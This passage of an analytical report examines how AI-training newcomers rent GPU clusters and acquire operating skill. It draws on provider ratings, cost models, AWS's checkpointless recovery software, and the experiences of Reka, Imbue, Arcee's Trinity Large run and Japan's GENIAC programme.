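| Gold-tier neocloud | Moves to a spare with licensed software (TorchPass) | 6.14% | 1.00 |
| Hyperscaler | AWS's checkpointless training | 10.53% | 1.10 |
| Silver-tier neocloud | Restarts from a checkpoint on a spare | 20.91% | 1.15 |

If the losses are shares of running time, a job that takes 60 days with the gold-tier provider would take about 71 with the silver-tier one. That delay would be a real handicap in a race, but it would not stop a determined buyer. A state that had stolen a good training recipe might well accept the delay if it had the chips.

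The table may overstate the differences between operators, because the three classes also use different recovery software. Nanos and colleagues assume that AWS's software slows training by 5%, which accounts for nearly half of the hyperscaler's loss. Without that penalty, the hyperscaler would be roughly level with the gold tier. The silver-tier customer has no such software, but could presumably license TorchPass, which Clockwork sells as a separate product. Some of the gap therefore comes from software the customer has bought or written.

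Many of the other inputs are assumptions too. SemiAnalysis assumes that the silver-tier provider has 60% more failures than the gold-tier one, and that it takes an hour to notice each failure and another hour to replace the server, while the gold-tier provider takes 15 minutes for each step. These numbers are plausible, but they come from SemiAnalysis's hands-on tests and its interviews with more than 150 customers, not from logs of real training runs. In the article, SemiAnalysis asks readers to send in failure data, even rough recollections of failures per week.

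Most of the hyperscaler's extra 10% comes from paid support and from setting up the network. Nanos and colleagues assume a month's paid trial to tune the network, then two engineers spending a week of every month on its problems. A month of set-up adds less than 3% to the rental on a three-year contract, but would add a third on a three-month contract. A newcomer that wants to try one run before committing would therefore pay far more for a difficult cluster than the table shows.

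CoreWeave's premium of 10–15% per GPU-hour is about as large as the gap in total cost between the gold and silver tiers. The comparison is loose because CoreWeave is not in the gold-tier blend, but it suggests that the best operators' higher prices offset most of the money they save customers, although customers still get their models sooner.

The gap nearly disappears for small jobs. In a second scenario, a research group rents 2,048 GPUs and runs many 64-GPU jobs with no special recovery software. The losses range from only 0.23% to 0.96%, although the silver-tier provider is again much slower to respond. Nanos and colleagues assume one failure per 25,000 GPU-hours for the better providers, so a 64-GPU job fails about once every 16 days, while a 4,096-GPU job would fail every six hours. Since a restart takes at least as long on the larger job, the share of time lost grows at least in proportion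 to the job's size.

A newcomer can learn a good deal by running small jobs with a cheap provider, and will lose almost nothing to faults. The newcomer needs a skilled operator when it moves to a large run, and by then it will know better what to ask for.

At the assumed failure rate, a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 15 minutes, so it would never make progress if each recovery took 40 minutes. That rate may be pessimistic, because Llama 3's training was interrupted once per 51,000 GPU-hours, but even Llama 3's rate would mean a failure every half hour. Below this scale an unskilled operator makes training slower and more expensive, and somewhere above it a run becomes impossible without software that keeps training through failures. SemiAnalysis's scenarios stop well short of that point, and the laboratories that have passed it publish little about how they did it.

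### Sellers who are beginners themselves

SemiAnalysis has rated providers since March 2025 in a series called ClusterMAX, the closest thing to an independent test of them. Its founder, Dylan Patel, has disclosed a personal investment in Fluidstack, one of the firms it rates (Scott 2026, *Reliability Tests Crown CoreWeave*).

In *ClusterMAX™ 2.0*, Nanos, Nishball and Shen (2025) reviewed 84 providers against ten criteria, including security, storage, networking, reliability and monitoring. They sent the providers the criteria in advance, tested clusters for about five days each and interviewed more than 140 customers. Only CoreWeave reached the top tier, Platinum, and five other providers reached Gold. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Cloud Reviews* lists another 12 as Silver and 19 as Bronze. More than half of the providers received none of these ratings.

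In one simple test, downloading a standard 22-gigabyte package of Nvidia's training software took under 10 seconds at CoreWeave, which keeps a local copy, and more than four minutes at many Bronze providers. A slow download does little harm in itself, but Nanos and colleagues use it as a sign of how carefully the provider has set up everything else. They think a company that fails simple tests like this will almost certainly fail at a training run of several weeks.

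Several providers were still learning to run training clusters when SemiAnalysis tested them. Some had first installed Slurm, the scheduler that many training customers expect, only about a week before they handed over a cluster for testing. Others were enabling fast networking for the first time under Kubernetes, the other common system for managing jobs. Others were patching serious security holes that they had just heard about from SemiAnalysis. Published criteria can evidently teach a provider quite a lot, but a customer who signed with one of these companies that summer would have been paying it while it learned. The AI start-up Reka had much the same experience with clusters it rented.

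The smaller 2.1 update of April 2026 added a few providers and more examples. At FPT Smart Cloud in Vietnam and at Ori, which ran clusters in London and Dallas, nobody had correctly set the keys that separate customers' network traffic, so the testers could see every other customer on the network. For a laboratory with a training recipe to protect, that is worse than a slow restart. Ori's software had also selected the wrong network cards, so chips could not exchange data at full speed. When the testers simulated a simple hardware failure there, 18 hours passed without an alert or a replacement server, compared with the one hour that the poor operator needed in the made-up example above.

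Good support sometimes makes up for an awkward product. Core42, a cloud company from the United Arab Emirates, supplied AMD chips with an unusual make of network card. None of the standard software packages worked with it, so the testers had to rebuild them from scratch. Core42's engineers helped throughout, even with the testers' own mistakes.

Nanos and colleagues concede that a five-day test cannot show how a cluster behaves over months. At one failure per 25,000 GPU-hours, a cluster of 32 GPUs would fail about once a month, so a tester who rents one for a week will usually see no failure unless they cause one. Simulating faults partly solves this problem, but it only tests for faults that someone has already thought of.

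The newest edition, *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), appeared in September 2026. It describes its ideal reader as a founder with perhaps billions of dollars to spend on computing who has never managed a large cluster, which fits the newcomer fairly well. It covers 77 providers and awards 19 medals, down from 37 the year before. The standards were stricter for this edition, so the drop does not mean that providers got worse. Nebius, a neocloud that had been Gold, joined CoreWeave in Platinum, and Google and Oracle were the only two in Gold.

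Scott describes one of the new tests, in which SemiAnalysis caused a fault in one of Nebius's Nvidia racks. The system flagged the fault at once and brought the affected server back without human help in 8 hours and 40 minutes, whereas other racks of the same type needed manual work. Although this result was impressive, the recovery took about 35 times as long as the 15 minutes that the April cost study allowed a gold-tier provider to replace a server. The two figures are compatible if the provider has a spare ready and repairs the broken server afterward, but the customer has to wait if all the spares are in use.

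The ratings also change quickly. The cost study's gold-tier provider was a blend of Nebius, Fluidstack and Crusoe. Five months later, Nebius was Platinum, Crusoe had fallen to Bronze, and SemiAnalysis listed Fluidstack as unavailable. A buyer who signed a three-year contract because of a Gold rating might see the provider downgraded within months, although a lower rating in a stricter test need not mean worse service.

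Scott recalls that CoreWeave mined cryptocurrency until it became a cloud company in 2020. It took about five years to become the best operator on the market, with very large orders to practise on. A state-backed company with enough chips and demand could presumably do something similar, even if nobody sold it help.

### Amazon's recovery software

In December 2025 AWS began offering customers a recovery system that Amazon had developed to train its own Nova models. *Introducing checkpointless and elastic training on Amazon SageMaker HyperPod* said the system came at no extra charge and reported that Amazon had used it to train the latest of them on tens of thousands of chips. A newcomer can therefore get at least part of Amazon's operating experience as a product.

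Checkpointless training has a separate method for shortening each stage of the restart. In an ordinary restart, thousands of processes contact one server to get the others' addresses, and that server becomes a bottleneck. In AWS's version, each process determines the addresses itself. The training text stays in each server's shared memory, so a process that crashes can use it again without reading it from disk. If only one process fails, only that one restarts.

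The main idea is to keep spare copies of the model inside the cluster. Data parallelism already puts the same model on several groups of chips, and AWS ensures that every piece of it, including the optimiser state, exists on at least two chips in different places. When a server fails, a spare takes over and copies the missing pieces directly from a working chip over the fast network, so the job doesn't have to load a checkpoint and repeats almost no work. Customers still need some ordinary checkpoints, because the system falls back on them if copying fails.

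AWS reports these recovery times on H100 chips:

| GPUs | Ordinary restart | Checkpointless |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 min 10 s | 50 s |
| 256 | 4 min 52 s | 47 s |
| 2,304 | 15–30 min | under 2 min |

Nanos and colleagues independently tested AWS's system with a simple job on four servers (32 GPUs) and confirmed the recovery time of 1 minute 45 seconds that AWS had advertised. The system detected simulated hardware failures in under two minutes and added healthy servers to the cluster in under 20. For large clusters, the only figures come from AWS, which claims goodput above 95% on clusters of a little over 2,300 GPUs. That is good, but the operators of the 32,000-GPU job did at least as well on a cluster 14 times as large, so AWS customers are probably getting somewhat less than the best operators achieve.

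Each extra copy takes up about as much GPU memory as one checkpoint, spread across the chips. For a model with 70 billion parameters, a checkpoint that stores 12 bytes per parameter, four for the parameter itself and eight for the optimiser's records, takes 840 gigabytes. That is about 3.3 gigabytes per GPU on 256 GPUs, or 13 on 64, out of the 80 that an H100 has. A team already using all its GPU memory has to process smaller batches or split the model differently, and either change usually slows training.

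Whether the slowdown is worthwhile depends on the size of the job. If the software slows training by 5%, as in the cost study, and cuts the time lost per failure from 40 minutes to two, it saves time overall only when failures come more often than about every 13 hours. At one failure per 25,000 GPU-hours, that means a job of roughly 2,000 GPUs or more. A team that trains on 256 GPUs would do better with ordinary checkpoints.

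Customers with unusual training code get less from the product. Some of the faster restart features work with PyTorch, the most common software for training models. The full system works only on AWS and, according to AWS's *Checkpointless training in Amazon SageMaker HyperPod*, builds on NeMo, Nvidia's training framework. AWS supplies ready-made set-ups for Llama and for OpenAI's open models. To use the full system, a laboratory that wrote its own framework would have to move its code to NeMo, and so would a thief who had stolen that code. Moving a large training program between frameworks can easily introduce the kind of silent bug that spoiled SmolLM3's second launch.

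The two main alternatives are TorchFT and TorchPass. TorchFT is free and comes from the PyTorch developers, but it slowed comparable jobs by more than 10% in SemiAnalysis's first tests. It also lets the number of working groups change from step to step, which changes the amount of text used for each update and can affect how the model learns. AWS, by contrast, compared its system with ordinary training on 256 GPUs and found that the loss matched exactly at every step. TorchPass causes no slowdown but requires a paid licence and some idle spares. It can also move work off a failing server before it stops working, which is useful because most faulty servers in large clusters decline slowly. Nanos and colleagues call fault-tolerant training a "secret sauce" of leading laboratories and of those willing to pay for a licence, but they add that on more than 1,000 GPUs the customer must still design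 its training code around the cluster's failures.

Neither AWS nor SemiAnalysis has looked at whether customers learn anything from using these systems. A team whose job recovers by itself in two minutes has little reason to find out why it stopped, which becomes a weakness if the team later has to move to a cluster without the service.

### AI agents that watch training runs

Recovery software handles machine failures, but vendors have so far given little help with judging training dynamics. AI agents may take over some of that work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measures how well the company's coding agents do its own research work. EconoTimes's *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's estimate, the agents succeeded without human help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in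 only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves finished models to users. For tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% in March to 35% in October.

A newcomer would not necessarily get the same 79%. OpenAI's agents work beside experienced staff who can take over the remaining fifth of the tasks, and most monitoring is probably routine, such as noticing a stalled job or a jump in the loss. The expensive mistakes are rare and may show no visible sign. To catch the bug in SmolLM3's second launch, an agent would have needed the previous model's test scores, and someone would have had to think to provide them. A newcomer has no such scores unless it stole the logs along with the recipe.

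It is unclear whether any cloud company sells an agent for this job yet. AWS's list of HyperPod features includes no agent that interprets loss curves or advises on restarts. One feature does automate a small decision of this kind: when a job gains or loses machines partway through, AWS's software keeps the total batch size constant and adjusts the learning rate. Customers can also set a general coding agent, which almost anyone can buy, to watch their logs. If agents keep improving at this rate, a newcomer may be able to buy much of the routine monitoring within a year or two, but it would still have to decide for itself whether to discard a trillion tokens of training.

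## What newcomers report after renting

Customers use a rented cluster for much longer than SemiAnalysis's testers do, and a few have published accounts of what broke and who fixed it.

### Two accounts from 2024

Yi Tay co-founded the AI start-up Reka after co-leading work on Google's PaLM 2 model, according to Latent Space's *The 10,000x Yolo Researcher Metagame*. In *Training great LLMs entirely from ground up in the wilderness as a startup*, a March 2024 post, Tay described the clusters of hundreds or thousands of chips that Reka had rented from several companies. The best had problems that an engineer could fix in a few hours, while the worst failed every few hours because of bad cables or faulty GPUs. Others had steadier servers but such slow storage that saving a checkpoint could time out. Even clusters from the same company could differ greatly. Some companies delivered months late,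 and some accidentally deleted checkpoints.

Tay called renting a lottery because a buyer could hardly tell beforehand what it would get. SemiAnalysis published its first provider ratings a year later, so newcomers are better informed now. Support varied too, from polite help to canned replies to blaming the customer for everything. Reka had to supply much of the lower-level operating skill it was paying for. Its engineers wrote their own tools for monitoring and faster checkpoints, and installed their own file system.

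Tay recalls that a 20-billion-parameter model at Google trained for a month without failing after someone accidentally left the job running. Tay suspected that the difference came more from the people who maintained the hardware than from the chips. Outside Google, Tay had to learn Nvidia's software and other standard tools almost from scratch, which is consistent with the study of heart surgeons.

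Judgement about training seems to have carried over more easily from one company to another. Reka could do only a few test runs, so it changed many settings at once and relied on intuition its staff had built up in earlier jobs. By Tay's account, Reka matched GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro in less than a year. A newcomer that recruits such people gets a skill that vendors seldom sell, but only for as long as those people stay. Tay went back to Google after a year and a half, having learned "a lot about infrastructure outside Google", according to *Returning to Google DeepMind*.

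Imbue, another start-up, chose to do much of the operator's work itself. *From bare metal to a 70B model* describes how its small team brought up 4,088 H100s in 511 servers, with help from the cloud company Voltage Park and the server maker Dell. About 10% of the servers failed to boot. A design mistake had split the network into eight separate parts, and around a quarter of the servers had internal cables that needed to be unplugged and reconnected. Imbue gives a rule of thumb that 3% of machines break each week, but adds that the same few machines break repeatedly. It therefore built up a set of machines that had proved reliable, and kept 10–20% more than a run needed. Experienced providers manage with 2–6% extra, so Imbue probably needed some of its spare machines because it was inexperienced. Imbue doesn't regret doing the work itself, because its engineers could trace a problem at any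 level of the system.

### Arcee's preparation

Arcee AI has given the fullest recent account of a newcomer that rented. For two years after its founding in 2023, the company did only post-training, which means adapting a finished model to a customer's needs, and a cluster of 64 H100s was enough. Its chief technology officer, Lucas Atkins, had built voice agents for cars before working on language models, according to *Tiny startup Arcee AI built a 400B open source LLM from scratch*. Arcee's staff, then, knew a good deal about models but had never done pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from trillions of tokens.

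Arcee AI's *The Trinity Manifesto* calls the company's first pretrained model, AFM-4.5B, a "can we do this at all" experiment. It had 4.5 billion parameters and was trained on about 8 trillion tokens. Arcee released it in July 2025 and immediately began planning a model almost a hundred times as large, with two smaller ones first as "training wheels".

| Model | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Largest cluster | Approximate time |
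|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity Nano | 6 billion | 1 billion | 10 trillion | 512 H200s | 30 days |
| Trinity Mini | 26 billion | 3 billion | 10 trillion | 512 H200s | 45 days |
| Trinity Large | 400 billion | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 2,048 B300s | 33 days |

Arcee said all four models cost $20 million in total, including salaries, computing, data and storage. Interconnects, a newsletter and podcast on AI research, quoted the statement in January 2026. Some press reports, including VentureBeat's, attribute the whole sum to the 33-day run. That run used about 1.6 million GPU-hours, which would cost $6.5 million at the $4 an hour that Nanos and colleagues assumed for similar chips. McQuade said that Arcee had committed 65–70% of its capital to the models and had largely stopped looking for revenue. A second failure on the scale of the first ten days, described below, might well have ended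 the project.

Atkins told Interconnects that thirteen people at Arcee worked on the 400-billion-parameter model every day. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) also credits seven people at Prime Intellect, which managed the clusters, and thirty at DatologyAI, which supplied the training data. Sirovatka and Jaghouar, the first two authors, both work for Prime Intellect. A newcomer who counts only the thirteen people at Arcee will badly underestimate the effort.

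DatologyAI curated all the pretraining text and used other models to generate more than 8 trillion tokens of it, mostly by rewriting good web pages in new forms, such as questions and answers. Prime Intellect also provided the clusters for this work, which peaked at 2,048 H100s. The text came in three phases, with more mathematics and code in the later ones. Atkins described DatologyAI as almost an extension of Arcee's own research team.

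### Faults in the machines and software

Arcee rented B300s, then Nvidia's newest chips, because it saw no other way to train such a large model by January 2026. Few people had run a big job on them. Prime Intellect could in principle sell Arcee its experience with earlier chips, but it had to learn about the B300 at the same time as Arcee. Irwin and Klenow found something similar in memory chips, where practice on one generation seldom helped with the next.

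GPUs failed intermittently during the run, often with the same error codes. New firmware gradually reduced the failures. Atkins said in the interview that the data centre took the cluster offline for a couple of days to install fixes.

The software was not ready either. Early nightly test versions of PyTorch 2.10 did not fully support the B300, and later ones ran more slowly on it. The engineers found a good version by binary search, testing the middle version and ruling out half the remaining range each time. Later in the run, they moved to a 2.11 version and gained about 5% in speed.

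To limit the time lost to failures, the team kept spare servers ready, put the data on fast shared storage and made the program that feeds in text start faster. An alarm went off if no training step finished within three minutes. At the failure rate that Nanos and colleagues assumed for the better providers, a job on 2,048 GPUs stops about every 12 hours, so noticing each stop after three minutes instead of an hour saves about 8% of the cluster's time. Somebody still has to find the faulty machine, and brand-new chips probably fail more often than Nanos and colleagues assumed.

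Some faults came from the team's own code. In early runs, some documents took minutes to split into tokens because the rule for handling numbers tried an enormous number of combinations on very long strings of digits. The team avoided retraining by replacing the rule with three simpler steps that give the same tokens for numbers of up to 510 digits. A provider that looks after servers would see only that the job had slowed down.

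### How the experts collapsed

The most serious trouble was in the training dynamics. Trinity Large is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and a router that scores each expert for the current token and sends the token to the four with the highest scores. One further expert handles every token. An ordinary model uses all its parameters for every token, but Trinity Large uses only 13 billion of its 400 billion, which makes it much cheaper to train and run.

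An expert learns only from the tokens it receives. If the router slightly favours one expert early in training, that expert gets more practice and improves, which gives the router more reason to choose it. Left alone, a few experts can end up with most of the work while the others learn almost nothing. Engineers call this collapse. They can watch for it with a measure called MaxVio:

MaxVio = (tokens sent to the busiest expert − average per expert) / average per expert

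MaxVio is 0 when tokens are spread evenly across the experts. In Trinity Large, each expert should receive one token in 64, so an expert that received every token would raise MaxVio to 63.

In the first few runs, the loss fell and the graphs looked much like those from Nano and Mini. After about a trillion tokens, MaxVio suddenly climbed, some experts collapsed, and the loss and test scores stopped improving. At the pace of the final run, a trillion tokens took about two days, so each attempt used nearly 100,000 GPU-hours before anyone could see it had failed. Atkins said the first ten days went this way. Ten days on the cluster would cost about $2 million at $4 per GPU-hour, or a tenth of Arcee's budget.

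When Hugging Face trained SmolLM3, comparison with an earlier model exposed a bug. With Large, similar graphs from the earlier models were falsely reassuring. Mini has 128 experts per layer and uses eight of them for each token, so each expert receives an average of one token in 16. In Large, each receives one in 64. The earlier models had tested most of the recipe, but not with tokens spread this thinly, which caused the trouble.

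The team tried three targeted repairs. It lowered the learning rate and made two changes to the steps that keep numbers inside the model at a stable size. Each repair helped for a while, and then the experts collapsed again. With little time left, the engineers decided to make six changes at once.

| Change | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| A new way to balance the experts, called SMEBU | The project's own method, briefly tested at very small scale |
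| 16-bit arithmetic in place of 8-bit | A return to a safer setting |
| A penalty, called z-loss, on very large output scores | Published work, including the OLMo open models |
| A second penalty for uneven use of experts within a passage | DeepSeek, GLM-4.5 and Xiaomi |
| Six ordinary layers before the first experts, up from three | The project's own adjustment |
| No attention between unrelated documents packed into one passage | Already common elsewhere |

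SMEBU changes a method that DeepSeek had published and that Arcee had used for the smaller models. That method adds a correction, b, to each expert's score when the router chooses. After every step it moves b up by a fixed amount γ if the expert received fewer tokens than average, and down by γ if it received more. The correction can therefore never settle: an expert that is 1% short of its fair share gets the same push as one that received nothing. SMEBU makes the push depend on the size of the shortfall:

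push = λ · tanh(2 · (average load − expert's load) / average load)

Here λ is the largest possible push, and the function tanh stays close to zero for small inputs and levels off at 1 for large ones. An expert with no tokens gets 96% of the largest push, and an expert that is 1% short gets 2% of it. The method also averages each push with earlier ones to smooth out noise.

After the six changes, the experts stayed balanced and the loss kept falling. But a bug had set the strength of one change, the z-loss penalty, to zero, so at most five could have stopped the collapse. The engineers found the bug later, when the model's largest output scores kept growing. They then switched the penalty on mid-run, following an example published by Marin, an open research project. They had to use a hundredth of the planned strength because larger values destabilized training.

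Nobody knows which of the other five changes worked, because Sirovatka and colleagues did not have time to test them separately. If a collapse takes a trillion tokens to appear, five runs that each leave out one change would take about ten days and another $2 million. Imbue's engineers had a rule to change only one thing at a time, which is better science, but Arcee had a rented cluster and a January deadline and was probably right not to do the same. The combination works for this model, but if Arcee builds one with more experts, it will not know which changes to keep.

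A thief would not need to know this if they had the final code, but code copied in the first week would give them a training recipe that fails after a trillion tokens.

According to the report's summary, all three Trinity models "completed training with zero loss spikes". This is true of the completed runs but leaves out the abandoned ones. Even those may have had no spikes, because a collapse shows up as a plateau in the loss. Glenn Lockwood, who writes about supercomputers, looked at the smooth curve in Arcee's release announcement and guessed from the design changes that earlier runs had failed. A newcomer who didn't make that inference could easily take the curve as evidence that a first large run goes smoothly.

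The team took one more risk before the last phase of the data. Long documents had been filling several consecutive batches, making the loss fluctuate from step to step. In small tests, a new program that drew at random on thousands of open documents cut this unevenness by almost half, and the engineers switched to it rather than saving it for a later model. The variation between steps then fell by a factor of 2.4, although the data mix changed at the same time. Atkins decided against using another promising technique, which arrived three days before fine-tuning, because nobody had tested it properly. Arcee could not have looked up what to do in either case, since such decisions depend on how much is at stake and how much time remains.

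### What Arcee bought, copied and learned

| Part of the work | Main source of the skill |
|---|---|
| Building and testing the cluster | Bought from Prime Intellect |
| Detecting faults and restarting | Bought, but learned together where the B300 was new |
| Tuning speed | Free software, which Arcee and Prime Intellect modified |
| Judging training dynamics | Publications and the team's own failed runs |
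| Deciding when to stop or change a run | Mostly Arcee's own experience |
| Choosing and generating the data | Bought from DatologyAI |

Arcee got good value from Prime Intellect. *The Trinity Manifesto* calls the company's "operational experience" crucial and says it was deeply involved in scaling up the training system, so Arcee was buying engineering support as well as a managed cluster. Arcee fared much better than Reka had with its providers two years earlier. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from a better market rather than a better choice of partner.

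The authors do not say who did what, so Prime Intellect's engineers may also have helped diagnose the collapse. If they did, Arcee bought some help with training dynamics too. That help would be hard to order in advance, because it depends on which engineers the provider assigns and how interested they are.

Arcee spent about two months choosing the design of its model, mostly by reading. Atkins looked for techniques that another laboratory had already used in a large model, or that came from a reputable team with convincing tests. For example, Atkins accepted Muon, a fairly new optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into changes to the parameters), because Kimi, a large Chinese model, had just been trained with it successfully, although nobody had compared Muon with the usual optimiser at that scale. Nathan Lambert, the interviewer, who works on open models at the Allen Institute for AI,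 said the institute would have wanted serious evidence of its own first.

The team took its Muon code from a public Microsoft project and built its training program on TorchTitan, free software from PyTorch's developers. It also adopted three published methods: DeepSeek's design for the experts, a form of attention tested by Qwen's developers, and a plan by MiniMax, another Chinese company, for increasing the batch size. These publications contain much of what other laboratories learned from operating experience. When a laboratory reports that a certain penalty kept its run stable, readers get the result of failed runs without paying for them.

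Publications can therefore partly make up for the lack of vendor help with training dynamics. They are free, and a supplier can't cut anybody off from them, which matters for a rival that would struggle to hire engineers. But frontier laboratories publish little about their current methods, and Arcee ended up replacing the published method for balancing experts, among other things. Practical details of running clusters were scarcer still in 2024. When Imbue released its scripts for checking machines, it described them as critical and often undisclosed, and Jonathan Frankle, an AI researcher, said "Nobody's released this" in a conversation that Imbue published.

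The lessons Arcee had to learn itself were mostly about its own combination of parts. The optimiser, the kind of router and the forms of attention were all known, but nobody had used them together with so many experts on B300s. Arcee could learn what had worked elsewhere from its provider and from publications, but it could only find out that this version would collapse by training it on a trillion tokens.

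### How good the model was

In July 2025, Atkins chose GLM 4.5 Base, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the target. Six months later, Trinity Large's base model scored competitively with it while using well under half as many parameters per token. That is an impressive result for a company's first large run, and it put Arcee where a leading Chinese laboratory had been when the project began. By January, Z.ai had improved its model twice through further post-training.

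The first public version of Trinity Large, called Preview, was weaker than it might have been because pretraining had used most of the cluster time. Post-training was Arcee's strongest skill, and the time lost to collapsing experts probably left less time for it. Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Preview*, the model's information page, lists 20 billion tokens of instruction tuning, while Atkins spoke of a dataset of 230 billion. Preview scored 63% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. A later version, still in training when Atkins gave the interview, was already at 75%.

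Arcee released its reasoning model, Trinity-Large-Thinking, in April 2026. The Decoder reported that it came close to Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest models then available, on agent tasks but was well behind on general reasoning. So a newcomer with $20 million, good partners and a few months of practice could train a useful model that was competitive in some areas. The model did not reach the frontier, and the leading laboratories have since moved much further ahead.

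The model was good enough to attract users and investment. In a customer story about Arcee, NVIDIA reports that people processed 3.37 trillion tokens with Preview in its first two months on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. In September 2026, investors valued the company at more than $1 billion. In *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation*, Dina (2026) cites a source's estimate that the round raised at least $150 million. Dina also reports McQuade's statement that Arcee is now chasing GLM Flash, another Z.ai model.

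Arcee's plans suggest that it wants to own more of the operation while still relying on vendors. According to NVIDIA, Arcee intends to build an "AI factory" with NVIDIA's products and use NVIDIA's Megatron software for large-scale pretraining. Megatron would replace tools Arcee has just learned to use, so some of its experience may not carry over. Trinity-Large-Thinking used the same base model as Preview, so it gives no evidence of how much cheaper or smoother a second large run would be.

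### Who writes these accounts

Reka, Imbue and Arcee all finished their models. A company that rented a cluster, spent its money and ended up with nothing useful has little reason to write about it, and may no longer have the staff to do so. This survivorship bias can be large. As a made-up example, suppose that only 30% of newcomers succeed, and that they are six times as likely as the rest to publish an account. Successes would then make up 1.8 / (1.8 + 0.7), or 72%, of the published accounts, even though most newcomers failed.

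A newcomer therefore can't estimate its chances from these accounts. They are better evidence that a small company can succeed, and of the kinds of problems it will meet. The three companies were also not complete beginners. Reka had people who had trained large models at Google, and Arcee had worked on other companies' models for two years. A firm or government agency with money but no experienced staff would probably have a harder time.

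Arcee's partners also had an interest in how the project was portrayed. Prime Intellect rents out clusters and DatologyAI sells data curation, and both helped write the technical report. The report mentions GPU faults but not the days when the data centre took the cluster offline, which were disclosed only in the Interconnects interview. NVIDIA's customer story goes further, praising training "without training loss spikes" and omitting the failed attempts. The Interconnects interview was friendly too, as Lambert says he and Arcee's leaders have become friends.

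Tay may have been able to be so blunt about the companies he criticised because he named none of them and had no provider as a co-author. The Arcee report is most believable in its embarrassing admissions, because its authors had no commercial reason to disclose that a bug had switched off one of their six repairs, or that they did not know which of the others had saved the run.

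## Projects in which vendor engineers worked with the customer

Vendors also publish accounts of customers they have helped. These are partly advertising, but they describe the engineers' work in more detail than most customers do. In Japan, AWS supported twelve organisations at once under a government programme. In the United States, AMD and IBM helped Zyphra train a model on hardware that few people had used for training.

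### Twelve organisations on Amazon's cloud

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) started the Generative AI Accelerator Challenge (GENIAC) in February 2024. The program gives companies money, mentoring and computing power to build their own models. AWS supplied the cloud for the second cycle, which began that October. According to AWS's *Beyond accelerators* (2025), the twelve participants started 127 servers with Nvidia H100s and 24 with Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, in a single day, and trained on them for the next six months.

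The 127 servers contain 1,016 H100s. An equal split would have given each organisation about 85. Hugging Face used 384 to train SmolLM3. At this size, broken machines are more of a nuisance than a danger, and a new team is more likely to lose time setting up the cluster.

AWS therefore gave the teams tested templates so they didn't have to design clusters themselves. One template used ParallelCluster, a free tool that builds a cluster for the customer to run, and the other used HyperPod, AWS's managed service. Both covered servers, networking, storage and monitoring. A team filled in a short configuration file, and AWS's software built the cluster from it.

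On October 3, 2024, AWS held a workshop for more than 80 people, who built practice clusters, ran a training job across several servers and set up dashboards for GPU errors and network traffic. Some of the advice came from a specialist team's work on a cluster of 2,000 H100 servers, about 16 times as many servers as the whole programme had. Participants rated their satisfaction at 4.75, presumably out of five, but that score doesn't measure whether their clusters ran better afterwards.

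An AWS engineer then worked with each team to set up its real cluster, test the network and fix any problems. During the six months, customers could ask for help in a chat channel shared with AWS. An account team looked after each customer, backed by lead engineers assigned to GENIAC, then the specialist team, and finally the engineers who build AWS's services. The AWS staff also had their own chat channel and met every week to review unsolved problems.

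Makoto Morishita of Future, one of the participants, said the company had worried about communication between servers, and that AWS's tools and engineers helped it start large-scale training quickly. AWS chose the testimonial, but it is specific and concerns a part of the work where AWS had a lot to offer. AWS mostly describes help with building clusters, finding faults and tuning speed, and doesn't mention help with interpreting a strange loss curve or deciding when to abandon a run.

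### How one customer's fault helped another

GPUs in different servers exchange data through NCCL, Nvidia's communication library. If NCCL has the wrong settings, training can run at normal speed on one server and slow down only when the job spreads to several. A new team could easily spend days looking for the cause in its own code.

AWS gives this as an example of a problem its engineers recognised as common and whose solution they shared across teams. The engineers kept a record of each customer's set-up and past problems, and compared notes at a weekly meeting. An engineer who had corrected one customer's settings could tell colleagues, who could check their own customers' clusters. The set-up sessions also included an NCCL test, which measures how fast the servers actually exchange data and can expose bad settings before training begins.

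A vendor sees many more failures than a single customer does. Nanos and colleagues assumed that good providers have one failure per 25,000 GPU-hours. As a rough estimate, a team with 85 H100s would then have a failure about every twelve days, or 15 in six months. AWS would see about one a day across the programme, or roughly 175 in the same period. If a fault causes 1% of failures, a single team will probably never see it, while AWS will probably see it once or twice and can tell the other eleven customers what to do.

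AWS also brought experience from outside the programme, because few participants could otherwise have learned from a 2,000-server cluster. Customers later did some of the teaching. At an April 2025 event for the third cycle, the company Classmethod shared what it had learned about HyperPod with more than 50 people.

GENIAC's participants had less to lose from such sharing than Kellogg's oil producers, because a ministry was paying to improve the whole country's abilities and a correct network setting reveals almost nothing about a model. So α in the earlier formula, the value of the seller's experience to a buyer, may have been quite high here for the lower layers of skill. AWS doesn't report how many fixes were shared or estimate how much time they saved, so the mechanism is plausible but has only one example.

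Sharing also required customers to be open with AWS. AWS's records listed each customer's model architecture, training software and servers, because an engineer can't diagnose much without this information. A laboratory with a secret architecture might refuse to disclose it. A thief would have to describe the stolen recipe to the vendor's staff to get the same help.

### What the twelve trained

Of the three models AWS names, probably only Stockmark-2-100B-Instruct-beta was trained from scratch. The other two, Llama 3.1 Shisa V2 405B and Llama-3.1-Future-Code-Ja-8B, are adaptations of Meta's Llama 3.1, as their names show. AWS also mentions a multilingual tourism model with 405 billion parameters, which was probably adapted too, since the largest Llama 3.1 is exactly that size. A fifth model, trained on Trainium, has 32 billion parameters and handles more than one kind of input. AWS does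 not say what it started from.

A team that adapts a finished model skips the stage in which SmolLM3's random seeds went wrong and the experts in Arcee's model collapsed, but it still needs a working cluster. If a checkpoint takes 12 bytes per parameter, a 405-billion-parameter model comes to 4.9 terabytes, and a team that updates every parameter needs at least eight H100 servers just to hold it. Such a project is a good test of the skills that AWS taught, but not of judgement about training dynamics.

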